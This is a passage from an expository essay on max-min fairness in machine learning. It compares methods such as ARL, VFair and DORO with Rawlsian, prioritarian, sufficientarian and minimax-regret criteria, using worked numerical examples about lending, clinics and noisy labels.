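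Lahoti and colleagues think ARL failed on COMPAS because the data contain noisy labels and reveal less about people's groups. A simple model predicted race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These figures support the explanation less than they appear to, because always guessing the largest group also gives high accuracy when nearly everyone belongs to it. For sex, accuracy was higher on COMPAS (78%) than on LSAC (58%).

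Cai and colleagues go further and let an algorithm form the groups. One model assigns people to groups while others learn a separate classifier for each group. Rationality and envy-freeness therefore apply only to those groups, so an ethnic group whose members are spread across several of them could still do worse than under a single shared model.

### Making everyone's loss similar

If everyone had the same loss, all groups would have the same risk, however one divided the population. VFair, the method of Wang and colleagues, therefore seeks to minimise the standard deviation of the losses, $\sigma$, without raising the average loss. A small $\sigma$ keeps the risk of any group that is not too small close to the average. For a group with a tenth of the data, the difference can't be more than $3\sigma$.

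If $\mu$ is the average loss, each training step gives person $i$ a weight of

$$\lambda + \frac{\ell_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, someone whose loss is one standard deviation above the average has a weight of 2, and someone one standard deviation below it has a weight of 0. The method adjusts $\lambda$ to avoid negative weights and to keep each step from working against the goal of lowering the average loss.

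Wang and colleagues had models predict the probability of an outcome and measured the squared error. On the law school data, VFair lowered the worst group's error from 0.198 to 0.191, while the average error barely changed (0.129 to 0.130). On COMPAS, the gap between groups shrank from 0.025 to 0.009, mostly because the best-served group's error rose. A more accurate probability changes a yes-or-no decision only if the prediction moves across the cutoff, which helps explain why VFair rarely improved such decisions.

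In the same tests, Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which is meant to protect the worst-served group, predicted a probability close to 50% for nearly everyone. This made the groups' errors almost equal, at about 0.25, but higher than any group's error under ordinary training. The method therefore levelled down, and the ordinary model dominated it on both data sets.

### Disadvantaged or mislabelled?

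All of these methods, to different degrees, treat a high loss as a sign of disadvantage, but it can also come from a mistake in the data. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, and the hospital's files show that 900 recovered and 100 did not. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The 100 entries are clerical errors and everyone recovered, so the model should predict a 100% chance of recovery.
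- Recovery is partly a matter of luck, and the model should predict 90%.
- The 100 patients belong to a group in which the disease takes a different course and nobody recovers. Under minimax with squared error, the model should predict 50%.

The data are the same in each case, so no method can make the right prediction in all three without further information.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed how much this matters in practice. On COMPAS, two robust methods, including Hashimoto and colleagues', had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and their results fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 1,000 cases that an ordinary model fitted worst, about a fifth of the training data, and both methods became stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and the robust methods got much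 worse. Some of the removed cases could have been correct records of people the model did not fit, but the label-flipping experiment shows that errors alone can cause the problem.

Zhai and colleagues propose ignoring the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each training step and concentrating on those with the highest losses among the rest. On the celebrity photographs in CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% when training concentrated on the highest losses, and 72.2% when it also ignored the most extreme ones. On COMPAS, all three figures were between 68% and 70%.

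The smallest group in the photographs made up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that ignores the 1% of examples with the highest losses could discard every member of a group it should protect. As the researchers enlarged the filter, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell.

ARL relies on mislabelled cases being scattered through the data, while a model's errors on a group cluster together. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random in the census data, ARL and the method of Hashimoto and colleagues did about equally well until 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, ARL did much better, although the wrong labels harmed both methods.

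Another possible clue is how losses change during training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that mislabelled examples have erratic losses, whereas examples from under-represented groups have steadily high ones. In its tests, the researchers mislabelled 10% or 20% of the images, and giving extra weight to high losses still worked better than assigning that weight at random. But the images were of animals and vehicles, and the labelling errors were random.

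In real data, errors may be more common in some groups, for example if doctors misdiagnose one ethnic group more often. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that even a method designed for noisy labels did much worse when the errors were concentrated in small groups. Their method starts from a small checked set of examples, with correct outcomes and known groups, and gives the small groups in that set more influence. It then raises the weight of training examples that resemble checked examples with the same outcome. A land bird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the checked waterbirds, so it gets little weight. The method had the highest worst-group accuracy in their comparisons, including when errors were concentrated in small groups, but it needs group labels for the checked set.

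Theory offers limited help. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gives the first rigorous guarantee, with an efficient algorithm, for training data that are partly corrupted and also differ from the data the model will be used on. The bound on the extra loss grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so quadrupling that share doubles the bound. The result covers only fairly simple models and protects a group only if its data are close enough to everyone else's.

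*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues that rare groups are harder to learn from a limited sample even when every label is correct. The theorem behind this is weaker than the claim. It shows only that a ratio of two groups' risks can't always be kept below one quarter, which could be true even if the risks were equal, since their ratio would then be 1. The general point still holds, for the reasons given earlier about small samples.

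Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality and admissions. The people it protects may not belong to the groups known to suffer from past discrimination, and the bound can be too loose to guarantee much for those groups. Whether people with high losses but no other disadvantage should count as worst-off is a separate question about justice.

### Labels for checking

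A developer without group labels also can't tell whether one of these methods has worked. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in a separate validation set to choose among their trained models, and none of the label-free alternatives they tried was satisfactory. On the celebrity photographs, two of their methods did best with $\alpha$ set to 25%, about thirty times the smallest group's true share, so a developer who followed the theory would have chosen a much worse setting.

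The most useful step is therefore often to obtain group labels for a small sample, even if the full training data cannot include them. People can volunteer the information for testing, and the US lending rule generally allows lenders to collect it when they need it to check that they comply with fair lending law.

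## How much others may lose for the worst-off

Even with reliable group labels and a training method that works, max-min fairness makes some people worse off, usually those outside the worst-served group. Among 1,000 users, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 prevents 8 errors in group C and causes 46 in groups A and B. Many people would accept this exchange, but under maximin the move would still be an improvement if it prevented only one error in C. A model with 71% accuracy for every group would also rank above Model 1, although it would prevent only one error in C and cause 191 in A and B.

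### Large losses and large numbers

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, states this feature as an axiom close to Hammond equity. Under the axiom, moving utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one is always an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer. Combining it with some milder conditions on a fair ranking gives maximin.

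Harsanyi objected that under the difference principle, a tiny gain to the worst-off can outweigh any loss to others. In one of his cases, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The second is dying of cancer, and the drug would extend his life by a few months. Under the principle, the doctor must give the drug to the second patient because he is worse off. In another case, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the life of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but society could pay for it only by denying some of its most gifted members a higher education. The principle requires the treatment no matter how many students lose their places.

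That last example combines two objections, one to the size of each loss and one to the number of people who lose. The second, which troubled Sen, applies even when no individual loses much. Suppose a change lowers group A's accuracy by one point and raises group C's by one point. If A has 700 people and C has 100, the change causes 7 errors and prevents 1. If A had 7 million people, the change would cause 70,000 errors and still prevent only 1, but maximin would judge it the same way in both cases.

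A defender of maximin can answer the objection from numbers by comparing people one at a time. Each member of A becomes one percentage point less likely to get a correct prediction, and each member of C becomes one point more likely. C's members have the stronger claim because they start worse off. On this view, adding up the losses of 7 million people is a mistake, because no single person bears the total. This answer doesn't work when the losses are large. In the move from Model 1 to 71% accuracy for everyone, each member of A loses 23 points so that each member of C can gain one, and comparing them one at a time makes the exchange look worse.

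Some losses fall on people outside the groups being compared. *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) describes an invented parole system that classifies 800 prisoners, 430 of whom would reoffend if released. Leben values release at +100 for the prisoner and detention at −100, or −200 if the prisoner would not have reoffended. Releasing someone who reoffends counts as −400 for the public. Black and white prisoners both average −5 under the system. Releasing everyone would raise both averages to +100, so maximin over the two groups favours it, although the public would lose 172,000. A developer who applies maximin therefore has to count everyone the system affects, or protect anyone left out with a separate constraint.

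### Rawls's replies

Rawls knew that the difference principle had implications like these, and he defended them with Kant's rule that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. He argued that society treats a person as a means if it denies them help because others would benefit more. Harsanyi answered that using a person's body or talents for others is very different from denying them a resource they had no prior right to. He added that if such a denial did count as using someone, giving absolute priority to one person's minor need would be a worse example, because it would sacrifice another person's major need. This is a good answer to the argument from Kant, but it doesn't address the argument from reciprocity.

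Rawls also thought that extreme exchanges would rarely arise in a society with just institutions. Kenneth Arrow partly agreed, according to Harsanyi. He expected maximin and utilitarianism to give similar results in practice, but thought maximin would be unacceptable in a world where they differed. Rawls made an exception for savings, because the difference principle forbids the present generation to save for later ones if they will be richer. He relied instead on a separate assumption that people care about their descendants.

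Correct predictions are harder to redistribute than income, so a developer can't safely assume that max-min fairness will rarely impose large losses on others for a tiny gain to the worst-off. Measuring the gains and losses lets the developer check for this before accepting them. In the hospital experiment, unlike in Harsanyi's cases, the worst-served group's accuracy rose far more than average accuracy fell, but in other data sets the gain may be tiny.

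Rawls's remaining reply is that maximin is not meant for small-scale choices. This helps a developer even less because, if Rawls is right, a developer choosing between two speech recognisers can answer Harsanyi's examples this way only by giving up Rawls's support for maximin.

### Three rival rules

The simplest alternative is the utilitarian rule of maximizing the average, $\sum_s \pi_s U_s(h)$, where $\pi_s$ is group $s$'s share of the users. This rule depends on how much people gain or lose and how many people do, but not on whether those who gain were already well served.

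*Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. A standard formula for it is

$$W_\rho(h) = \sum_s \pi_s \frac{U_s(h)^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is zero or more and sets the strength of the priority. When $\rho = 1$, the formula uses the logarithm of $U_s(h)$ instead. A small gain to a group at level $u$ has a weight of $u^{-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0$ every gain has the same weight, which gives the average. With $\rho = 1$, a point counts twice as much for a group with half the accuracy, and with $\rho = 2$ it counts four times as much. As $\rho$ grows, the ranking approaches maximin, but at any finite value a large enough loss to a better-off group can outweigh a small gain to a worse-off one.

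*Sufficientarianism* is the view that everyone should reach an adequate level. One version requires $U_s(h) \ge \tau$ for every group and then maximizes the average. Most groups of participants chose this rule in Frohlich and colleagues' income experiment, and it resembles the caps and minimum rates that some researchers propose for models.

| Rule | Choice among the five models |
|---|---|
| Highest average | Model 1 |
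| Prioritarian, $\rho$ from 0 to 7 | Model 1 |
| Prioritarian, $\rho$ from 8 to 13 | Model 5 |
| Prioritarian, $\rho$ of 14 or more | Model 2 |
| Every group at 75% or more, then highest average | Model 5 |
| Maximin | Models 2, 4 and 5 tie |

If the developer had only Models 1 and 2, the prioritarian choice would switch to Model 2 between $\rho = 8$ and $\rho = 9$. These are high values, since at $\rho = 8$ a point gained at 70% accuracy counts more than ten times as much as a point gained at 94%. Someone who gives the worse-off only moderate priority would therefore choose Model 1, as the utilitarian does.

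A threshold avoids this difficulty by ruling out Model 1 directly, but the result depends on where the developer sets it. A threshold of 70% allows Model 1, and no model meets a threshold of 80%. Once a model meets the threshold, further gains to the worst-served group have no special weight. If the developer had another model with accuracies of 93%, 84% and 76%, a threshold of 75% would favor it over Model 5 because its average, 89.5%, is higher. Maximin would favor Model 5, which is two points more accurate for C. A threshold is easiest to defend where accuracy has a natural minimum, such as the level below which a voice assistant is too frustrating to use.

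### What to weight and what to measure

The group weights can matter more than the strength of the priority for the worse-off. If each group has the same weight whatever its size, Models 1, 2 and 5 all average 83.3%, and Model 2 ranks first at any positive $\rho$. Even without any priority for the worse-off, equal weights make a correct answer for someone in group C count seven times as much as one for someone in group A.

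*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) gives a reason to weight groups by size. If a developer splits a group into subgroups that the model serves equally well, nobody's situation has changed, so the score should stay the same. With three equally weighted groups, splitting group A in two would raise its members' combined weight from a third to a half. Size-based weights avoid this and also answer the objection from numbers.

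The same paper asks whether a developer should apply these formulas to utility at all, since most training minimises a loss. Cousins derives a measure of overall harm, called *malfare*, from the usual axioms for welfare:

$$M_p(h) = \left(\sum_s \pi_s R_s(h)^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

With $p = 1$, malfare is the average risk, and as $p$ grows it approaches the highest group risk. Cousins shows that minimising malfare over error rates is the same as maximising some welfare function over accuracies only in the average and worst cases.

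In the five-model example, malfare selects Model 1 at $p = 2$, Model 5 at $p = 3$ and Model 2 at $p = 4$. These exponents are much lower than before because group C's 30% error rate under Model 1 is five times group A's 6%, while A's 94% accuracy is only about a third higher than C's 70%. The same exponent can therefore imply very different priorities for errors and accuracy. A clearer way to express the priority is to state how much more a one-percentage-point improvement should count for C than for A, starting from Model 1. The developer moves to Model 5 when that improvement counts about 8 times as much for C on the accuracy scale, or about 12 times as much on the error scale.

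Working with losses has two practical advantages. Most welfare formulas need utilities that are never negative, and a developer generally can't convert a loss with no upper limit, such as squared error, into such a utility without changing which model is best. Malfare is also easier to estimate, because a small error in a group's risk changes it only a little, whereas a small error in measuring a utility close to zero can greatly change its logarithm. Cousins proves that, for many kinds of model, if ordinary training can succeed with a limited amount of data, so can training for any of these malfare measures. In those cases the compromises can be trained too, so a developer isn't forced to choose maximin.

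### A less pessimistic veil of ignorance

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, judge a model by how someone would value it if they might turn out to be any of the people it makes predictions about. As in Harsanyi's version, every position is equally likely, but here the chooser is averse to risk. A person's *benefit* $b$ depends on how the prediction compares with what they deserve, so someone whose predicted salary is too low has a low benefit. The chooser values that benefit at $b^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This ranks models the same way as the prioritarian formula with $\rho = 1 - \alpha$, though the extra weight on low benefits comes from aversion to risk.

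In their example, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin favours the first model because one person would lose 0.02 under the second, although the other four would gain between 0.1 and 0.5. Heidari and colleagues' measure favours the second. In the prioritarian formula, $\rho$ would have to be almost 65 for the first model to rank higher. The example is a fair test of the large-loss objection, and it is hard to believe that the first model is better.

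Heidari and colleagues train a model by minimising the ordinary loss while keeping the average value of $b^\alpha$ at or above a chosen level. In their experiments, a higher level or greater aversion to risk made the model less accurate. A higher level also consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates, even though the method used no group labels. Its effect on demographic parity was less consistent.

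This constraint sets a minimum for the average, so it doesn't guarantee any individual a minimum. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the average value is the same whether five people each get a benefit of 1 or one gets 0 and the other four get about 1.56 each. Since $\rho$ stays below 1, the method also gives the worst-off only mild priority.

Cousins changes the original position to allow compromises between the average and the worst case. In the 2023 version, a "Dæmon" designs a world and an "Angel" then decides who the Dæmon will be in it. If the Angel can pick anyone, the Dæmon should design the world by maximin. If the Angel can choose only among certain lotteries, the Dæmon can also consider other positions.

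Suppose the Angel can raise the Dæmon's chance of being in a group to at most double that group's share of the users. In the worst case, the Dæmon has a 40% chance of being in A, 40% in B and 20% in C. Model 1 then has an expected accuracy of 86.0%, against 84.4% for Models 2 and 5. If the Angel can triple the chances, Model 2 is best, with 82.6% against 82.0% for Model 1. This version suits a developer who isn't sure what share of future users each group will make up, and it offers a reason for caution that does not assume the worst case is certain.

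An even simpler compromise in the same family is a weighted sum of the average accuracy and the lowest group accuracy. Model 5 scores higher than Model 1 when the lowest group accuracy gets more than about 18% of the weight.

### Who pays when groups have separate thresholds

In the five-model example, helping C always makes A or B worse off. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study yes-or-no decisions in which this need not happen. They assume that the decision maker can set a different rule for each group and say yes to any number of people. They look for decision rules that are efficient in a new sense, meaning that no other rule does better on either the decision maker's own goal or a fairness score without doing worse on the other. The score can be based on maximin, prioritarianism, sufficientarianism or equality.

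Every efficient rule provably uses one cutoff per group, applied to each person's probability of the relevant outcome, such as repaying a loan. A lender that approved some people in a group at random could do better by swapping approvals between people with different probabilities, without changing the group's average utility. An efficient rule sometimes approves the people below the cutoff rather than those above it.

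Wilms and Heitz's example fits a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and seriously harms those who don't. The hospital does best by its own measure if it treats everyone with at least a one-in-three chance of having the disease, but patients do best if it treats only those with at least an even chance. Wilms and Heitz required the average benefit to be nearly equal in two groups. Under most of the efficient rules, the hospital treated the members of one group who were *least* likely to have the disease and refused the rest.

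Their worked examples cover only equality. Maximin would never make the other group worse off here, because that helps nobody, and the hospital can help the worse-off group by raising its cutoff from one third towards one half. The whole loss then falls on the hospital. This makes Harsanyi's objection much weaker, because a loss on the hospital's own measure is not a loss to a patient unless it leaves less money for other care.

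The law may forbid separate cutoffs for different groups, but removing group membership from the data doesn't necessarily prevent them. On US census data, Wilms and Heitz found that an earlier fairness method had learned to approximate separate cutoffs without access to group membership.

### When there is not enough for everyone

If a clinic has a fixed number of scans, each scan given to one group leaves one fewer for the others. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) define a group's utility in such cases as the number of successful allocations per member, such as cancers found. They show that maximin then equalizes this utility across groups, provided that each group could benefit from more of the resource and the institution can adjust each group's allocation separately.

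If the disease is also equally common in every group, this is the same as *equal opportunity*, the parity measure that requires equal recall. If it is more common in one group, equal opportunity gives that group more scans than maximin does, because finding the same share of its cases means finding more cases.

Maximin can cause very large losses when an institution knows less about one group than another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic has 100 scans for two groups of 1,000 people, and that 100 people in each group have cancer. Good medical records identify 100 people in the first group who each have a 90% chance of cancer. The second group's records are so poor that everyone in it appears to have a 10% chance. The table shows how the clinic would divide the scans.

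| Rule | Scans for group 1 | Scans for group 2 | Cancers found in group 1 | Cancers found in group 2 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Prioritarian, $\rho = 0.5$ | 90 | 10 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Prioritarian, $\rho = 1$ | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Prioritarian, $\rho = 2$ | 25 | 75 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Maximin | 10 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Maximin finds 9 more cancers in the second group than the highest-total rule, but 81 fewer in the first. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this loss has no general limit. If the disease were ten times rarer and the groups ten times larger, so that the clinic could still find 90 cancers in the first group, maximin would find only about 2 in total.

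Economists call the rule in the $\rho = 1$ row *proportional fairness*. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that it achieves at least half of the highest possible total when there are two groups of equal size and the probabilities are accurate. They also propose *achievable equal opportunity*, which gives each group the same share of what it could get if it received the whole resource. In this example, the first group could get 90 and the second 10, so an even split gives each of them half, as $\rho = 1$ does. For any number of groups $m$, achievable equal opportunity achieves at least $1/m$ of the highest total.

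The clinic example also shows why a developer can't choose $\rho$ once and use it everywhere. With the five models, a value of 7 was too low to change the choice, but here a value of 1 moves half the scans. This is because the groups' accuracies were fairly close together in the five-model example, whereas in the clinic the highest-total rule finds 90 cancers in one group and none in the other.

The second group's poor records cause the problem, and none of these rules addresses them. Suppose the clinic could improve the records enough to identify 100 people in that group who each had a 30% chance of cancer. Under maximin, the clinic would then give that group 75 scans instead of 90 and find 22 or 23 cancers in each group instead of 9.

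## What counts as utility, and who counts as worst-off

The clinic in the last example measured utility by the number of cancers it found, while most max-min methods measure it by correct predictions. A developer who uses maximin has to choose a utility measure and a list of groups, and either choice can change which model ranks best.

### Accuracy and welfare

Rawls's difference principle is about primary goods such as income and wealth, and accuracy is not among them. An accurate model may help people get such goods, but how much it helps depends on how others use its predictions and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

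Suppose 100 people in the worst-served group apply for a loan, and 70 would repay it. Repaying the loan raises a borrower's utility by 1 unit. Defaulting lowers it by 4, through fees and a damaged credit record, and being refused leaves it unchanged.

| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Correct predictions | Net benefit to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous model | 90 | 68 | 22 | 76 | −20 |
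| Cautious model | 45 | 43 | 2 | 71 | +35 |

The generous model approves twice as many people and is more accurate, but it leaves applicants worse off on average than if the lender had refused them all. The cautious model is better for applicants whenever a default harms them more than 1.25 times as much as a repaid loan benefits them.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses a study of mortgage applications that raises the same problem. The study compared an ordinary classifier with a fairer one, which raised approvals of Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and total lending to them from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But it also raised false positives across all applicants by 362%. Buijsman takes these to be loans that people can't afford, and thinks it plausible that Black applicants ended up worse off. This is a guess, because the study did not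 report how the false positives were divided between groups.

He proposes using the difference principle to choose between fairness measures. The developer first finds the kind of error that most affects people's welfare and focuses on the measure that tracks it. In lending, that error is the false positive. In cancer diagnosis, it is probably the missed case, as long as doctors check a positive result before starting treatment. The developer then chooses the trade-off between that measure and accuracy that gives the worst-off the highest absolute level of welfare.

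The second step follows Rawls more closely than the first. A lender can equalise false positive rates by lending more recklessly to the better-off group, which helps nobody in the worse-off group. A developer who can estimate welfare well enough to take the second step could compare the models by welfare directly, without choosing a fairness measure.

Buijsman admits that such estimates are difficult, especially over the long term, and suggests starting with the good that the decision distributes, such as loans. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) uses a similar measure, defining a group's utility as the share of its members who receive a positive decision. Hu and Chen trained a linear classifier on census income data and limited how strongly its scores could vary with sex. Tightening the limit never reduced the classifier's loss. Over some ranges it raised the loss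 without changing any decisions, and at other points it left both men and women with fewer positive decisions. A developer who always prefers the tighter limit will therefore sometimes choose a model that is worse for both groups.

This is levelling down in decisions rather than in errors, and a good reason to check who gains from a parity constraint. But the share of positive decisions is also an imperfect measure, since it implies that the generous lender serves its applicants twice as well as the cautious one.

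In *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues measured the lender's expected profit and the applicants' utility on a German credit data set. The lending rules that best balanced accuracy against equal recall often did poorly on these two measures. When the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each group to maximize the worst-off group's utility, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility. When they made the groups' utilities equal, the lender lost more than a quarter of its maximum utility.

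These percentages depend on the value assigned to each outcome, and that value may differ between groups. Wrongly refusing a loan does more harm to someone who cannot borrow elsewhere. *Objections to John Rawls's difference principle* (Edward, 2026) summarises Sen's similar objection to Rawls that people with the same income can differ in what they can do with it. Two groups may therefore not be equally well off even if they have equal accuracy or receive equal numbers of loans. Comparing the satisfaction of different groups of chatbot users is even harder.

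### When the labels record discrimination

Measured accuracy is only as reliable as the labels in the data. For example, a company might train a hiring model on managers' past ratings of workers in two groups, A and B, where half of each group is good at the job. The managers rated everyone in group A correctly, but they rated 20 of every 50 good workers in group B as poor.

A model that reproduces the managers' ratings perfectly has a measured accuracy of 100% for both groups. One that correctly identifies every good worker has only 80% for B, because its predictions differ from the managers' ratings for 20 of every 100 workers in that group. A developer who applies maximin to these figures picks the first model, which rejects two fifths of B's good workers.

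The training methods described earlier can't correct this. If an algorithm gives group B more weight, the model learns to copy the managers' ratings of B more closely. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem either, because the same managers rated those workers.

Researchers often call noise in the data "label bias", which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes as somewhat confusing, because "bias" here suggests discrimination rather than statistical bias. Random mistakes and discrimination also affect measured accuracy differently. If the managers had made their mistakes at random, no model could have predicted them, and the error rate for B would have been visibly high. But a model can learn to predict a consistent prejudice, so the prejudice may not raise the error rate at all.

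Outcomes that look more objective have similar problems. The COMPAS data record arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approved them.

The best remedy is evidence that doesn't come from the biased source, such as sales figures or independent assessors' new ratings of a sample of workers. Without such evidence, demographic parity has an advantage over maximin because it doesn't use the labels. Buijsman assumes that talent is equally common in every group and recommends a version of demographic parity for jobs and education, where Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. In the example, demographic parity would correctly lead the company to select half of each group. But the company still wouldn't know which half of B to select, and a model trained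 on the managers' ratings would still rank those workers inaccurately.

### The highest error and the least advantage

Even with reliable labels, the group with the highest error may not be the one with the least money or power. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a margin of error of 6.9 points.

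The women's error is lower partly because they were paid less. Outside managerial jobs, 26% of the men and 9% of the women earned more than $50,000, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone in this group would be wrong for those same percentages of men and women.

When maximin is applied to error rates, men are the worst-off group. It favors any model that lowers men's error, even slightly, as long as women's error stays no higher than men's. But if employers use the predictions to decide what someone is worth, the most harmful mistake is underestimating a high earner. The model made this mistake for 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. The margins of error overlap, so the true difference could be zero. If the difference is real, maximin applied to this mistake gives priority to women instead.

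Buijsman argues that the worst-off are those who are worst-off in society as a whole. He thinks fairness research has neglected people of low socio-economic status because it grew out of concerns about discrimination by race, sex and similar attributes. Even in healthcare, he would judge fairness by the welfare of the socially worst-off rather than that of the sickest patients.

This view has a consequence that he does not discuss. Let $b_s$ be how well off group $s$ is without the model, and let $g_s(h)$ be what model $h$ adds. The developer then chooses

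$$\arg\max_{h \in H} \; \min_{s \in S} \; \big(b_s + g_s(h)\big).$$

A single model rarely changes who is poor. If the gap in $b_s$ is larger than any model could close, the poorest group is worst-off under every model, and the rule simply picks the model with the highest $g_s(h)$ for that group. Suppose a poor group starts at 20 and a rich one at 40. If one model adds 2 for the poor group and 1 for the rich, and another adds 1.9 for the poor group and 10 for the rich, the rule selects the first.

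Counting a group's whole position in society as utility is closer to Rawls's own question than comparing error rates, but it makes the losses to everyone else harder to limit. A poor group keeps absolute priority however well the model serves it, whereas if utility is accuracy, the group loses its priority once the model serves it as well as the others. Someone who defines utility this broadly therefore has more reason to prefer prioritarianism to maximin.

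### Outcomes that are hard to predict

Men's incomes in the census data may also be harder to predict. Chen and colleagues examined this by splitting each group's error into noise, bias and variance, a split that Zietlow and colleagues later used for images. Noise is the loss that remains even with the best possible prediction. They measured bias and variance against the *main prediction*, the one that training produces most often across different samples of data. Bias is the loss from the difference between the main prediction and the best possible one, and variance is the average loss from the difference between each trained model's prediction and the main one.

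For example, if people with certain inputs have a 70% chance of repaying a loan, the best prediction is that they will repay, and the noise is 30%. If nine out of ten training samples lead to that prediction, there is no bias and the variance is 10%. The average error is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%, which is 4 points above the lowest possible.

A developer can estimate how much of the error would remain with unlimited data by training on samples of increasing size $n$ and fitting the curve

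$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the noise plus any remaining bias. On the census data, the gap between the sexes in missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. Chen and colleagues estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives.

One method gave a lowest possible error of between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. This suggests that noise explains much of the men's higher error. But the evidence is indirect, because such estimates rely on assumptions about the data and nobody has the best possible classifier to compare them with.

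Better inputs might reduce this noise. In managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, perhaps because the recorded inputs explained men's pay better. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories could help.

### The largest loss or the largest regret

A group with noisy outcomes can dominate the minimax objective because its loss stays high whatever the developer does. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) warns that researchers who combine results from several sites and minimise the largest risk may fit their model to a few noisy ones. An alternative is minimax regret, which first subtracts the lowest loss each group could have had:

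$$\min_{h \in H} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \Big(R_s(h) - \min_{h' \in H} R_s(h')\Big).$$

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difference with two groups. The outcome is always 0.1 in one group, and 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The developer must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone, and the loss is the squared error.

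| | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Predict 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which raises the steady group's loss by 0.21 and lowers the noisy group's by 0.03. Noise accounts for 0.25 of the noisy group's loss, and no prediction could remove it. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

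Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which regret does worse. In slightly modified notation, three models have losses for two groups of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4). Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so the regret rule selects the second model. Compared with the third, this lowers the first group's loss by 0.01 and raises the second group's by 0.5. Minimising the largest loss selects the third model, which they consider arguably the right choice. The first group's regret under the second and third models is high only because the first model is perfect for it, but that model is useless for the second group.

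Regret measures how much higher a group's loss is because it shares a model with other groups, not how well off the group is. Someone who is refused a loan because of noise is harmed just as much even if no available model could have avoided the mistake. Regret also depends on what data the developer chose to collect. Poor records raise the lowest loss a group can have, so a neglected group can have zero regret despite a high loss. A developer should therefore look for better inputs before treating a group's high loss as noise. Regret is most useful when no better inputs are available and protecting the noisy group would harm the other groups far more than it would help that group.

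Regret isn't always comparable between groups either. Han and colleagues used US income data to make 400 comparisons, covering every state, two ways of dividing people and four possible inputs. They measured how far each group's loss could fall below that of a simple default. In 26% of the comparisons, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. Their measure of relative improvement, described earlier, doesn't change if all of one group's losses are multiplied by a constant, so the developer doesn't need to know how much a unit of error matters to each group. But the measure also doesn't show which group is worse off in absolute terms.

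Minimising regret can also overfit. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) tested ways of compressing measurements of people's movement into a short summary. Full minimax regret gave the largest typical reduction in worst-group regret on the training data, but a milder penalty that also took average error into account gave a larger reduction on held-out data, with a smaller trade-off.

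### Redrawing the groups

In 1973, J. E. J. Altham objected that the result of applying the difference principle depends on how we divide people into groups. As Edward describes it, Altham gave an example in which one of two economies is better under the principle when there are three groups, but the other is better when two of those groups are merged. The same thing happens with the invented models from earlier, in which groups A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of users. The table shows the worst-served group's accuracy under three ways of dividing the same people.

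| | A, B and C separate | B and C merged | A and C merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Model 2 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Model 5 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.0 |

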